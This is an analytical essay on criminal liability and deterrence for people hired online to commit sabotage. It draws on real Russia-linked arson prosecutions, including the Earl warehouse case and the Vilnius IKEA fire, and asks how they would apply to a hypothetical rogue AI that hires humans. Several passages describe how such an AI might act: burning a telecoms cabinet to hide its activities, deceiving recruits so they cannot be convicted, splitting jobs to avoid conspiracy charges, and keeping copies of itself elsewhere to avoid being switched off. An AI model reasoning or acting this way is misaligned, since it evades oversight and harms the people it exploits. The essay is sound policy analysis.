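England also protects some people whom traffickers force to commit crimes. Section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives an adult a defence if slavery or trafficking compelled her to commit the crime and a reasonable person in her position would have had no realistic alternative. A child does not have to show compulsion, only that the crime was a direct consequence of the exploitation and that a reasonable child in the same position might have done the same. The defence does not cover many serious offences, including arson, so it could help a teenager who moved money for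 the AI but not one who burnt the cabinet.

Prosecutors can still decide that a trial would not be in the public interest. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated the rights of two Vietnamese teenagers by prosecuting them for work on cannabis farms without properly assessing whether they were trafficking victims. Many American states let trafficking victims have some convictions removed.

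The 2015 Act defines slavery and trafficking through offences that a person commits, so a prosecutor could argue that a teenager exploited only by a rogue AI does not qualify for the defence. A court might interpret the Act generously, since it would be perverse for a child to lose protection because his exploiter was a machine. Parliament could settle the matter by saying that the defence applies whether or not a human was responsible for the exploitation.

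### Agreeing with a machine

Conspiracy lets prosecutors charge people for agreeing to commit a crime, often long before anyone starts it. In England, the Criminal Law Act 1977 requires an agreement with "any other person or persons", and American federal law also requires two people. If the fire-setter has dealt only with the AI, he probably hasn't conspired with anyone.

The Model Penal Code's definition of conspiracy comes closest to covering a person hired by a rogue AI. Under the code, each defendant's guilt depends on his own intentions, so in states that follow it, someone who agrees to a crime with an undercover officer can be guilty even though the officer is only pretending to agree. The code still refers to an agreement with another person, but a prosecutor could argue that a man who thought his handler was human was just as culpable. That argument would probably fail in England,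 because he would only have tried to conspire, and the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 rules out a charge of attempted conspiracy.

The gap matters mostly in the early stages of a plan. If police found messages in which the man agrees to burn the cabinet next week, and a human had sent the orders, they could charge both people with conspiracy. If an AI had sent them, police might have to wait until he did something else. Once he has bought petrol for the fire, they can charge him with possessing something he intends to use to damage property, which carries up to ten years in prison in England. A charge of attempt requires him to go beyond preparation.

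Prosecutors can also look for an agreement among the hired people. The fire-setter and the driver travelled together, so they might have conspired with each other (unless she was under duress). Most of the recruits in ICCT's dataset worked with others. An AI that understood conspiracy law could avoid such agreements by giving each person a separate job, although some jobs need two people in the same place.

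A hired person can't excuse himself by saying the AI talked him into it. The nearest example is *R v Chail*, though nobody hired Chail. According to the judge (Hilliard 2023), Chail bought his crossbow on 9 November 2021 and joined the chatbot app Replika on 2 December. Police arrested him on Christmas Day in the private grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook wrongly says Buckingham Palace). He pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Queen, carrying an offensive weapon and making threats to kill.

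Krook writes that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement to be part of the reason for the crime. But Hilliard, the judge, was more cautious in his sentencing remarks. He cited one psychiatrist who thought that Chail would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement, and another who thought that the chatbot may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard gave weight to Chail's delusion that he would be united with the chatbot's character after death, but found that Chail had formed the plan before he became mentally ill. Chail also told police that he gave up because he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live.

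Chail received nine years in custody, starting in hospital, with five more on licence. The judge reduced each sentence because of his mental disorder. For the first offence, this reduced the sentence from six years and eight months to five and a half years, before a further reduction for pleading guilty. A hired person who was mentally ill when an AI persuaded him might get a similar reduction, but he would still be guilty.

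### The Earl prosecution

The National Security Act 2023 gives British prosecutors stronger charges when a foreign state is behind a crime. Its sabotage offence, for example, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Many of its offences depend on the "foreign power condition" in section 31. Prosecutors usually meet it by showing that the defendant acted for or on behalf of a foreign power, and that he knew this or ought to have known it from other things he knew. Someone who ignored obvious signs that he was working for Russia could therefore meet the condition without knowing that he was.

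Dylan Earl and Jake Reeves were the first people convicted under the Act for activity linked to a foreign state, according to the CPS, the public prosecution service for England and Wales. The judge set out the facts in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025). In June 2023, Earl joined a Telegram channel of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. An account called Privet Bot, apparently run by a human, then offered him money for "missions". One was to burn a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine.

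Earl offered the job to Reeves, an online contact, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah recruited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver. On 20 March 2024, Rose poured petrol around the building and lit it while Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl. Sixty firefighters dealt with the fire, and the damage and related costs came to about £1.3 million. The men were a few metres from a block containing flats. Earl's handlers thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee.

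Prosecutors used the 2023 Act against only the two organisers. Earl pleaded guilty to preparing attacks on a restaurant and wine shop owned by a Russian dissident, and Reeves pleaded guilty to agreeing to accept a benefit from a foreign intelligence service. For the warehouse fire, all five men faced the ordinary charge of aggravated arson, which covers people who intend to endanger life or are reckless about whether they do. Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty to the arson, and a jury convicted the other three.

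The driver also stood trial, and the jury acquitted him. According to the CPS, camera footage and phone data showed that he had driven the men to and from the estate in his own car, and they had stopped for petrol on the way. He is the closest real counterpart to the van renter, because the prosecution could prove that he drove the men but not that he knowingly took part in an arson.

Mensah, Rose and Asmena did not know about Wagner until afterwards, so prosecutors did not argue that the foreign power condition applied to them. But the judge treated their crime as connected to terrorism, which makes a sentence heavier. The defence argued that this was unfair to people who hadn't known the purpose of the fire. The judge disagreed, comparing them to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case without asking what is inside. The theft is more serious if the case turns out to hold medicine that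 a gravely ill person needs than if it holds someone's lunch. The terrorism connection still increased the men's sentences, but by less because of their ignorance.

The Central Criminal Court sentenced Mensah to ten years, Asmena to eight, and Rose to nine plus ten months for carrying a knife. Because of the terrorist connection, each will serve all but one year of his arson sentence in custody. Earl received 17 years, according to CFJC Today. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed* gives a total of 29 years for him and Reeves, which leaves 12 for Reeves.

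If a rogue AI had arranged the same fire for its own purposes, the arson convictions would probably have been the same. Without a foreign power behind the crime, the charges under the 2023 Act would have failed unless the defendants intended to benefit one. A pro-Russian recruit could therefore still be guilty of sabotage under the Act if the AI posed as a Russian agent, but someone who only wanted the money would not be.

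The terrorist connection would also be doubtful. The judge found one because the people who ordered the fire wanted to intimidate supporters of Ukraine and advance a political cause. An AI that has a telecoms cabinet burned to hide its activities has no such cause, and it is unclear whether a court could attribute a purpose to it. The people it hired might therefore serve less time than Mensah, Rose and Asmena, despite doing the same thing and knowing just as little about the reason.

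One of Earl's contacts, Ashton Evans, received part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire. The jury convicted him of failing to disclose information about terrorist acts. But English law imposes no general duty to report crimes, so someone who turned down a job from a rogue AI and didn't report it would usually commit no offence.

### Krook's twenty combinations

Krook works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired person would be liable. The results are as follows:

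| Scenario | User | AI | Developer | Hired person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| A user deliberately gets an agent to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users give the instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
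| Agents recruit other agents, which hire people | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of twenty combinations, he counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which it depends on the facts, and nine in which the party is not liable. These totals require counting "very unlikely" as a no and the two "unlikely" entries as depending on the facts. The tally makes the gap look wider than it is, because five of the nine negative results are for the AI, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario, and the unidentified user escapes because police can't find him, whatever the law says about his conduct. The tally also doesn't show how common each scenario would be.

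The first row covers the case closest to a rogue AI. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and it hires people on Fiverr to set up an illegal pyramid scheme, to the user's horror. The hired people are the only ones who might be guilty. Krook warns that police could have a strong incentive to pursue them if they are the only people anyone can identify. Similarly, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, according to Just Security.

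In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that a person who helps with or encourages one crime is not guilty of a worse one just because he foresaw it. Foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer that he intended to assist or encourage the worse crime. If the fire-setter brought a knife and killed an engineer who tried to stop him, the student would not be guilty of murder just because he had thought someone might get hurt. Krook says that a user who asks for one crime and gets a worse one is responsible if he foresaw the worse one as a possible result, but he cites *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1984 Privy Council decision whose rule the court rejected in *Jogee*.

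### Strict liability for people who could not have known

Krook proposes filling this gap with strict liability for users and hired people where the risks are common knowledge. Strict liability means a person can be guilty without intending harm, knowing about it or being careless. Krook says it encourages people to be vigilant, and points to its use against chemical companies that pollute waterways. For users, he also draws on the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for the harm it does.

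The proposal could be very harsh on hired people. Krook imagines an AI that prepares a terrorist attack by paying different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find the location of a sporting event and buy tickets. Each errand is legal, and nobody who does just one could guess its purpose. Under a truly strict rule, the person who bought the backpack could be guilty. Few people would think he deserved that, and it's hard to see how he could have avoided it except by refusing all errands for strangers.

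Like workers on RentAHuman, he might not know that his client was an AI, so a warning that AI agents sometimes commit crimes would not help him much.

English courts have long been wary of convictions like this. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had rented out rooms in a farmhouse, and her tenants smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis. The House of Lords quashed the conviction, holding that courts should presume a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has made clear that it does not. The US Supreme Court applies a similar presumption to federal crimes.

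The law does accept strict liability for some lesser offences. If the van's insurance covered only the renter, he committed one in England by letting the woman drive it, even if he honestly thought she was covered. He would normally face a fine and penalty points for this, and he could have avoided it by reading the hire agreement, though he could not have learned about the firebomb that way.

Krook may not intend anything so strict. Elsewhere he suggests that hired people could have a duty to take reasonable care, such as by asking questions before accepting a huge transfer of money from an AI. That would be liability for negligence, which is easier to defend. The van renter would not be liable if his story about the film crew was plausible, while the student might be guilty because he had noticed that something was wrong. Even so, a prison sentence for failing to ask a question would be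 severe, and a worker who needs the £300 may find the job hard to turn down.

Strict rules make more sense for labour-hire platforms than for individual workers. Unlike a worker, a platform can check who its clients are, compare thousands of tasks and pay for insurance.

### Other ways to fill the gap

Lawmakers could instead focus on the people who build and run AI systems. Krook would make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and would hold developers strictly liable for harm on a scale that threatens society. He also cites an Australian approach that treats a company's policies and systems as evidence of its state of mind, so that prosecutors needn't find one guilty executive. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest gathering evidence by examining what goals an AI pursued, what it could predict and what safety measures it had, and then mapping how the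 choices of developers, companies and users contributed to the harm.

Warnings would probably matter a lot in such cases. Just Security compares developers with Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or been out of control. She had not wanted anyone to die, but a jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's highest court later held that the charge required her to know she was endangering life. A developer that kept selling an agent after repeated reports that it was recruiting people for crimes would have a weaker defence than one that had no warning. Neither prosecution would help if the AI came from an unknown source or if its developer was in a country that refused to cooperate.

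*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents and requiring companies to design them to refuse illegal actions, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent designed this way would not order the fire, so no hired person would stand trial for it. Current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts with some reliability, the paper notes. But O'Keefe and his colleagues do not expect agents to follow the law by default, and a rogue AI is by definition one whose design has already failed in some way. The proposal could reduce the number of rogue AIs, but it would help little in dealing with those that remain.

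A new offence of knowingly helping a rogue AI would address a different gap, which may let someone knowingly lease a building for the AI's computers without breaking any law. The offence could cover anyone who provides premises, computers, money or labour to an AI system that they know is outside its developer's and user's control. It would cover the helpers whom the AI would find hardest to replace, without criminalising the van renter. Its main weakness is that prosecutors would have to prove the person knew the client was a rogue AI, which the client has good reason to hide.

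Parliament could lower the requirement to suspicion, as it did for money laundering, but that would bring back some of the unfairness of strict liability. The Proceeds of Crime Act reduces this unfairness by protecting people who report their suspicions and get consent before they handle the money. A similar rule would give the student a safe option when he notices that the pay is too high. He could report the parcel before delivering it, and the police would hear about the cabinet while it was still working.

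## Whether the threat of punishment deters people from taking the work

The student who thinks £300 is too much for twenty minutes' work can report the parcel or simply turn down the job. Deterrence is the effect of the threat of punishment on whether he takes the job. It differs from incapacitation, which prevents further crimes by locking up the person who would commit them. A handler can replace a jailed worker, but replacements become harder to find if most people refuse the job.

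### A simple decision rule

As an illustration, suppose a person accepts a job if

w > e + q × p × S

Here w is the pay and e is what the worker could have earned legally in the same time. He thinks there is a chance q that the task is criminal and, if it is, a chance p that he will be punished, which would cost him S in money terms. This is a simplified version of the economic model of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968.

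In each of these hypothetical cases, the job pays €1,000 and the punishment would cost the person €20,000:

| Person | e | q | p | e + q × p × S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it is a crime, has other work | €300 | 100% | 20% | €4,300 | Refuses |
| Hardly suspects a crime, has other work | €300 | 5% | 20% | €500 | Accepts |
| Knows it is a crime, has no other work, expects to get away with it | €0 | 100% | 2% | €400 | Accepts |

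The unsuspecting person faces the same police and the same law as the one who refuses, but he doesn't think the threat applies to him. He would turn the job down if he thought the chance of a crime was above 17.5%. If he still thought it was 5%, the punishment would have to cost him more than €70,000 to make him refuse. The knowing person with no other work would refuse if he thought the chance of punishment was above 5%.

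### Certainty and severity

Under this rule, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity. Durlauf and Nagin use a similar product, the chance of punishment times the length of the sentence, to compare spending on police with spending on prisons. But people seem to respond much more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency.

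Nagin narrows the claim in a later review, *Deterrence*. Almost all the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people is about the chance of being caught, so it doesn't show that sending more of those caught to prison would deter anyone.

Some of the best evidence on whether harsher punishment deters crime comes from what happens when young people reach the age at which adult courts handle their cases. In Florida, where that age is 18, Lee and McCrary found a drop in offending at the 18th birthday so small that it could easily have been chance. Hjalmarsson found that young American men in a survey thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to go to jail for stealing a car once they reached the age for adult courts, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

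Helland and Tabarrok did find evidence of deterrence from California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with 25 years or more in prison for a third serious conviction. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with only one. Helland and Tabarrok also calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented.

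Nagin suggests that the certainty of punishment may matter more than its severity because someone who is arrested can lose his job and his friends' respect whatever the sentence. Suppose that €12,000 of the €20,000 in the illustration comes from the arrest itself and €8,000 from the sentence. Doubling the chance of arrest and punishment from 20% to 40% raises the expected loss for someone who knowingly takes the work from €4,000 to €8,000, while doubling the sentence raises it only to €5,600. This explanation fits some recruits badly, since a man with no job who has travelled to a country where nobody knows him has less to lose from an arrest.

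Later reviews mostly agree with Nagin. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to good lawful jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of punishment. For England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing*, completed in 2024, found no robust evidence that harsher sentences generally deter more. Tyler (2025) ranks the certainty of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. These reviews draw on much of the same research, so they do not independently confirm one another.

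Severity might still matter when people expect to be caught. Paternoster and Iovanni discuss an older hypothesis that harsh punishment deters only if it is likely enough to be a credible threat. Similarly, under the decision rule, adding €10,000 to the punishment raises the expected cost by €2,000 for a knowing person who thinks he has a 20% chance of being punished, but by only €200 for one who thinks the chance is 2%. In *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), which introduces their book, the criminologists Daniel Mears and Mark Stafford complain that most research ignores how certainty, severity and speed interact. If they are right, the usual finding about severity may arise partly because offenders rarely expect to be caught.

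### How well this fits people recruited online

Most of the evidence on whether a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes from studies of visible policing. In one randomised experiment that Nagin describes, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. He thinks police deter crime mainly by being visibly present. He found little strong evidence that arresting people after a crime deters others, and he doubts that better investigations do much to raise the risk of being caught.

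Hired saboteurs are hard to deter because police usually find them after the attack, through their phones and payments. A recruit accepts the job at home, with no police in sight. He may see a guard at the warehouse he is sent to, but the handler can choose an unguarded warehouse.

Better tracing can deter recruits only if they know about it. Pickett and Roche (2016) point out in *Arrested Development* that deterrence theory assumes people's sense of the risk follows the actual risk, and that research has failed to support this. Police could double the share of recruits they catch without convincing teenagers on Telegram that they are more likely to be caught.

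For young recruits, the studies of what happens at 18 are directly relevant. If young people already involved in crime barely react to the much heavier penalties of the adult courts, harsher sentences for teenage saboteurs probably won't put many of them off. (The studies covered ordinary crime, and a terrorism charge might frighten a teenager more than a charge of stealing a car.)

Impulsive people are also hard to deter, because they may not think about punishment before acting. The Sentencing Council suggests that deterrence might work better for crimes that people plan or commit for money, though it treats this as a question for research. Burning a warehouse for a fee usually involves both. The recruit has to agree a price, buy petrol and travel to the site, so he has several chances to change his mind. But he may have answered the first message on impulse. If the handler starts him on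 small jobs and works up to arson, as ICCT describes, each job he gets away with may convince him that the risk is low.

The rule doesn't account for debt. To someone who must find €1,000 by Friday or lose his flat, the money is worth much more than €1,000, while prison is only a possibility. A spokeswoman for KAPO, the Estonian security service, told OCCRP that most collaborators live in deprived circumstances, have a criminal background and act for money. In Poland, a former intelligence officer estimated that money is the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases, according to RUSI. Poorer recruits may also accept less money. One participant in RUSI's workshop said handlers often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they pay recruits in Western Europe.

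### What recruits risked, and what they got

Daniil Bardadim, the Ukrainian who set fire to the IKEA shop in Vilnius, was 17 when he agreed to the work, and the terms he accepted are unusually well documented. He had left Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and his recruiters found him in Poland, according to Polskie Radio's *Lithuania sentences teenager for Ikea arson linked to Russian intelligence* (2025). Euronews (2025) reports that at a secret meeting there, he and another person agreed to attack shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia for €10,000 and a BMW.

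On 8 May 2024, he planted a timed device in the shop, and it started a fire overnight. Nobody was hurt. He filmed the fire, sent the footage and went to Warsaw to collect a BMW, according to Euronews' *Lithuania says Russian military intelligence behind Ikea arson attack in Vilnius* (2025). RUSI says he received a used car but never got the €10,000.

He then went back to Lithuania, picked up fire-setting materials stored there and took a bus towards Riga to carry out another attack. Police arrested him on the way, on 13 May, according to bb.lv's *Обвиняемый в Литве в поджоге Ikea украинец планировал повторить теракт в Риге* (2025). The arrest came within five days of the first attack and probably prevented the second, but the threat of arrest had not deterred him from either.

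Bardadim pleaded guilty. Prosecutors asked for four years, bb.lv reports, and as a minor he could have received up to ten. He also faced a civil claim for €485,000 in damage to the shop. In November 2025, the court sentenced him to three years and four months, according to LRT's *Man sentenced in Lithuania over attack on behalf of Russian intelligence* (2025).

Suppose he had no legal earnings to give up and thought he had a 20% chance of being punished. Leaving out the car, under the rule he should have accepted €10,000 only if the punishment would cost him less than €50,000, or €15,000 for each year of the sentence he eventually received.

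The bargain looks even worse for Serhiy S., the refugee convicted over the planned arson in Wrocław. He had reportedly been offered $4,000, and the court gave him eight years, according to RFE/RL. Even if he valued a year of freedom at just $10,000, the offer made sense only if he thought the chance of punishment was below 5%. He was 51, so teenagers aren't the only people who judge these offers poorly.

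Perhaps neither of them made a calculation like this or knew what sentence he could get, and a sentence can't deter someone who has never heard of it. The Sentencing Council notes that little is known about what offenders understand of sentencing.

These cases include only people who accepted the work. Someone who read the same offer, thought about prison and deleted the message doesn't appear in any court record, and there may be many such people. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, told OCCRP that mass recruitment through social media has a low success rate, but he did not say how much fear of punishment contributes to that.

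RUSI argues that light penalties weaken deterrence. In its example, someone who sets fire to a paint factory near a refinery and a major river might face only a minor arson charge, even though the fire could have spread and polluted the river. RUSI thinks light penalties also fail to show the public how serious the consequences of such work can be.

Bardadim and Serhiy S. received substantial penalties, and the research gives little reason to think a few more years would have deterred them. RUSI's case is stronger for minor jobs, such as painting graffiti or installing a camera. Nagin thinks extra punishment deters less the longer the sentence already is, so going from almost no penalty to a short sentence should deter more than going from eight years to ten. He cites a randomised trial in which the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue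 fines. A modest but likely penalty for graffiti might therefore stop some recruits before a handler offers them arson. RUSI gives no figures on how penalties affect recruitment, so this is a guess.

### Warnings before someone accepts

Punishment cannot deter people who don't suspect a crime, so some campaigns try to make them suspicious. German security agencies have used social media to warn people against becoming disposable agents. Ukraine's security service asks the public, including teenagers, to report recruiters through a chatbot. Europol, the EU's police agency, promotes the #DontBeAMule campaign about money mules, who let criminals move money through their bank accounts.

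A campaign can also warn people that they may never be paid. RUSI's participants said that saboteurs often don't receive what the handler promised, and some wanted campaigns to stress that recruiters treat saboteurs as expendable. If both people who accepted in the illustration believed they had only a 30% chance of getting the €1,000, the offer would be worth €300 to them, and both would refuse. This warning could deter people who aren't afraid of the police, and Bardadim's missing €10,000 would be a good example to use.

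An AI could respond to the threat of punishment by paying reliably. A worker would have some reason to trust a client they had never met if a labour-hire platform held the money in escrow.

Police usually can't tell how many people a warning campaign has deterred. They can count the mules they identify and arrest, but that number may go up because they are looking harder, and it leaves out everyone who saw the warning and said no.

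The closest measured results come from focused deterrence, in which police and their partners directly warn a small group of people they believe are likely to offend. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called gang members to meetings and told them that if there was any serious violence, they would use every legal means against the gang, including prosecutions for unrelated drug dealing. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime* combines 50 controlled evaluations and finds 23% less crime in the treated groups than in the comparison groups. Nagin is more cautious, because early reports of very large effects were followed by much more modest estimates.

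A campaign against sabotage would probably achieve less than that. The Boston police knew which gangs they were warning and could carry out the threat, but nobody knows which of the people who see a poster about disposable agents will be offered work. To narrow the audience, RUSI suggests aiming warnings at recent migrants, diaspora communities and teenagers, including at the cash desks where recruits exchange cryptocurrency for cash. But a recruit at a cash desk has often already done a job, in which case the warning could only deter him from doing another.

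A labour-hire platform could show the warning just before a worker accepts a task. It could measure the warning's effect by showing it to a random half of workers and comparing how many in each half accept or report suspicious tasks.

A general warning on every task would probably do little. To change the unsuspecting person's mind, it would have to raise his estimate of the chance of a crime from 5% to more than 17.5%, and suggesting that ordinary deliveries are that risky would be misleading. The platform would do better to warn only about tasks with specific signs of trouble, such as an unnamed client paying five times the usual rate to move a sealed parcel. Some honest clients would lose workers. A worker who reads the warning and goes ahead may also find it harder to convince a court that he suspected nothing.

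Identity checks on workers could make the threat of punishment more credible, because a worker whose passport the platform has verified knows that police can find him. If platforms also checked clients, a rogue AI would need a stolen identity or a human front to pass, and workers could treat an unverified client as a warning sign.

A knowing recruit could avoid these checks by going to Telegram. But an AI that wants unwitting workers would have more trouble finding them there, because people are more likely to be suspicious of a stranger offering money on Telegram than of a client on a well-known delivery platform.

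RUSI also recommends rewards for reporting recruitment attempts or suspicious financial offers. In the illustration, the knowing person with no other work gains €600 by accepting, after allowing for the risk of punishment. If police paid €700 for a genuine report, he would gain more by reporting the handler. The reward would have less effect on the unsuspecting person, who thinks there is only a 5% chance that he has anything to report. It could also attract false reports, so police would need to check each one before paying.

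### Whether the AI itself can be deterred

The threat of punishment could make people more expensive for a rogue AI to hire or make its plans more likely to fail, even though imprisoning a courier does not punish the AI that hired him.

In the illustration, the AI would have to pay the knowing person with other work more than €4,300 to take the €1,000 job. An AI with plenty of stolen money might pay that. But it could save money by lying, since the unsuspecting person will do the same job for anything over €500. Heavy punishment for knowing recruits would therefore give the AI a reason to recruit people who suspect nothing, whom courts often can't convict.

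The expectation of failure might deter the AI more, but only if it loses something by failing. In the earlier calculation, a plan that needed five hired people succeeded 17% of the time when the handler couldn't replace anyone. Suppose success is worth 100 units to the AI and an attempt uses 5. The expected gain is 17 units, well above the 5 used, so the AI tries. Kannik makes a similar point about Russian recruiters, who can tolerate a low success rate because each attempt costs so little.

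The result can change if a failed attempt leads police to the computers the AI runs on. Say this happens after 20% of failures, and the AI rates losing them at 100 units. The expected loss is 0.83 × 0.2 × 100, or about 17 units, and the 5 units for the attempt bring the total to about 22, so the AI would do better to give up. If it has a copy elsewhere and rates the loss at only 20 units, the total falls to about 8 and it tries again.

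This suggests that a courier's sentence would matter less to such an AI than what he could tell investigators. The sentence would matter mainly because it might give him a reason to talk.

An AI might judge these risks better than a teenager would, since it could read every published judgment and news report about similar cases. But it would still have to guess the chance of arrest, because those records leave out most of the people who got away. It would also need to care about the future to be deterred. A rogue AI that expects its developer to find it and switch it off next week has little to lose from a failed attempt.

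## How wartime unemployment changes who will take the work

Whether a person accepts a handler's offer depends partly on what he could earn legally in the same time, which is the opportunity cost of the illegal work. War destroys legal jobs when shelling closes factories, customers flee, and checkpoints keep farmers from their markets. If the opportunity cost falls as a result, the same payment should attract more people.

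The International Labour Organization estimated in May 2022 that Russia's invasion had eliminated 4.8 million jobs in Ukraine, about 30% of the pre-invasion total. In Sudan, where the army and a paramilitary force have been at war since April 2023, the World Bank estimated that unemployment rose from 32% in 2022 to 47% in 2024. The wars have also driven many people from their homes and separated them from neighbours and relatives who might have helped them find work. In 2025, the International Organization for Migration estimated that about 3.7 million people were displaced within Ukraine. Its January 2025 estimate for Sudan was about 11.5 million.

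Unemployment may stop rising before a war ends. By 2024 many Ukrainian employers were short of workers, because millions of people had gone abroad and the army had taken many of the men who stayed. A town full of displaced families may have little work while a city a few hours away has vacancies, so the national rate is a poor guide to how easily a handler could hire in either place.

### Taking a job, breaking the law and asking questions

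Poverty can make a person willing to take any paid task, or to commit a crime he would once have refused. It can also leave him unable to risk asking who is paying. These changes matter to different handlers, though people often treat them as one. A handler who wants a warehouse burned needs someone who will commit a crime, while one who wants a parcel collected needs only someone who will take the job without asking about the client.

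A small payment can be enough to recruit a saboteur. Slidstvo.Info's *In Ukraine, Contract Saboteurs Fuel Propaganda About a Pro-Moscow Resistance* reports that in April 2025 Victor Gherus, a 26-year-old Moldovan, set fire to a bag and wedged it into a cabinet of railway signalling equipment in central Ukraine. He had left prison a few months earlier, after four years for a drug offence, and could earn only €10 to €15 a day loading goods at a market. His handler had sent $200 for travel and promised another $100 for the work, which Gherus planned to share with a friend, Iurie Lupu. Half of the $100 would have been about three to five days' pay at the market. The authorities caught both men within 48 hours, and a court sentenced each to ten years.

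Gherus says he realised the job was connected to the war only when the handler told him to write a sign reading "Ukraine Against". A convicted man has reasons to say this, but it is plausible, since he had dealt with an account under a false name. He did know he was setting fire to someone else's property, so he was willing to commit a crime without finding out whom it was for. Moldova is not at war, and Gherus's trouble finding work probably had more to do with his record than with the war in Ukraine.

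Under the decision rule from the discussion of deterrence, people take a task only if it pays more than the legal earnings they would lose plus the expected cost of punishment. This suggests that losing a job affects people's willingness to do lawful-looking work much more than their willingness to commit obvious crime. The table uses the same invented numbers as before: €300 in legal earnings, a €20,000 punishment, a 20% chance of punishment if the task is criminal, and a 5% chance, in the errand-taker's view, that the errand is criminal.

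| Situation | Least he would accept for an errand he hardly suspects | Least he would accept for a known crime |
|---|---|---|
| Has other work | €500 | €4,300 |
| Loses that work | €200 | €4,000 |
| Also has less to lose, so punishment would cost him €12,000 | €120 | €2,400 |
| Also thinks the chance of punishment is only 5% | €30 | €600 |

Losing his job lowers the minimum pay he would accept for the errand by 60%, but for the crime by only 7%, because most of the pay for the crime compensates him for the expected punishment. His minimum for the crime falls much further if arrest would no longer mean losing a job and a home, or if he thinks the police have stopped working. War can cause all these changes at once, so it is hard to attribute a rise in recruitment to unemployment alone.

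The table is for a task that takes long enough to cost him €300 in legal earnings. Many errands take an hour, and an employed person can do them after work, so he gives up little more than an unemployed person would. For these errands, unemployment matters mainly because it makes him need the money more.

### What studies of armed groups have found

Nobody seems to have measured how war affects the number of people who accept tasks from strangers online. The closest evidence is about people who join armed groups, which is usually far more time-consuming and dangerous than delivering a parcel.

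Some of the evidence comes from Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas and right-wing paramilitaries both recruited rural workers. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas 2009, the draft of an article published in 2013) compares about 900 municipalities between 1988 and 2005. World prices for coffee and oil rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with fighting in any one municipality. If a price change affects violence, the effect should be largest in the places that produce the most of that commodity.

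Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, so a fall in its price reduces rural wages. Between 1997 and 2003 the price fell by 68%. The draft estimates that this led to 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties in the average coffee municipality than in places without coffee. Wages in coffee areas also fell, as they must have if the opportunity-cost argument is right. Some paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the official minimum wage, and former guerrillas told interviewers that in hard times even food and clothing could be a reason to join.

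Oil had the opposite effect. It employs few people but brings in a lot of money, which armed groups can steal by tapping pipelines or taking royalties from local governments. When the oil price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 13% in the average oil-producing municipality and 27% in the average municipality with a pipeline. Dube and Vargas call this the rapacity effect.

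They also tested other explanations for the coffee result. One was that farmers had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and so attracted drug gangs, but satellite images showed no extra planting in coffee areas. Another was that the government had stopped fighting there, but its own attacks increased. Bananas, sugar, palm and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold followed the same pattern as oil. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that wages affect recruitment, but the effect is modest. When the coffee price fell by two thirds, each kind of violence increased by less than a tenth.

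*Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) comes closer to observing individual choices. It studied 1,123 men in Liberia, many of them former fighters, who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A lottery decided who got a place on a programme of farm training and counselling, followed by tools and supplies to start farming. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who took part were earning about $12 a month more and spending roughly a fifth fewer hours on illicit work, though they had generally not given it up.

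Recruiters were then looking for Liberian mercenaries to fight in a war in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, which gave an unplanned test of the programme. Men who had been through it showed less interest in going. Illicit work and interest in mercenary work both fell most among men who had not yet received their supplies and expected a cash payment later. Training without supplies or money appeared to have little effect.

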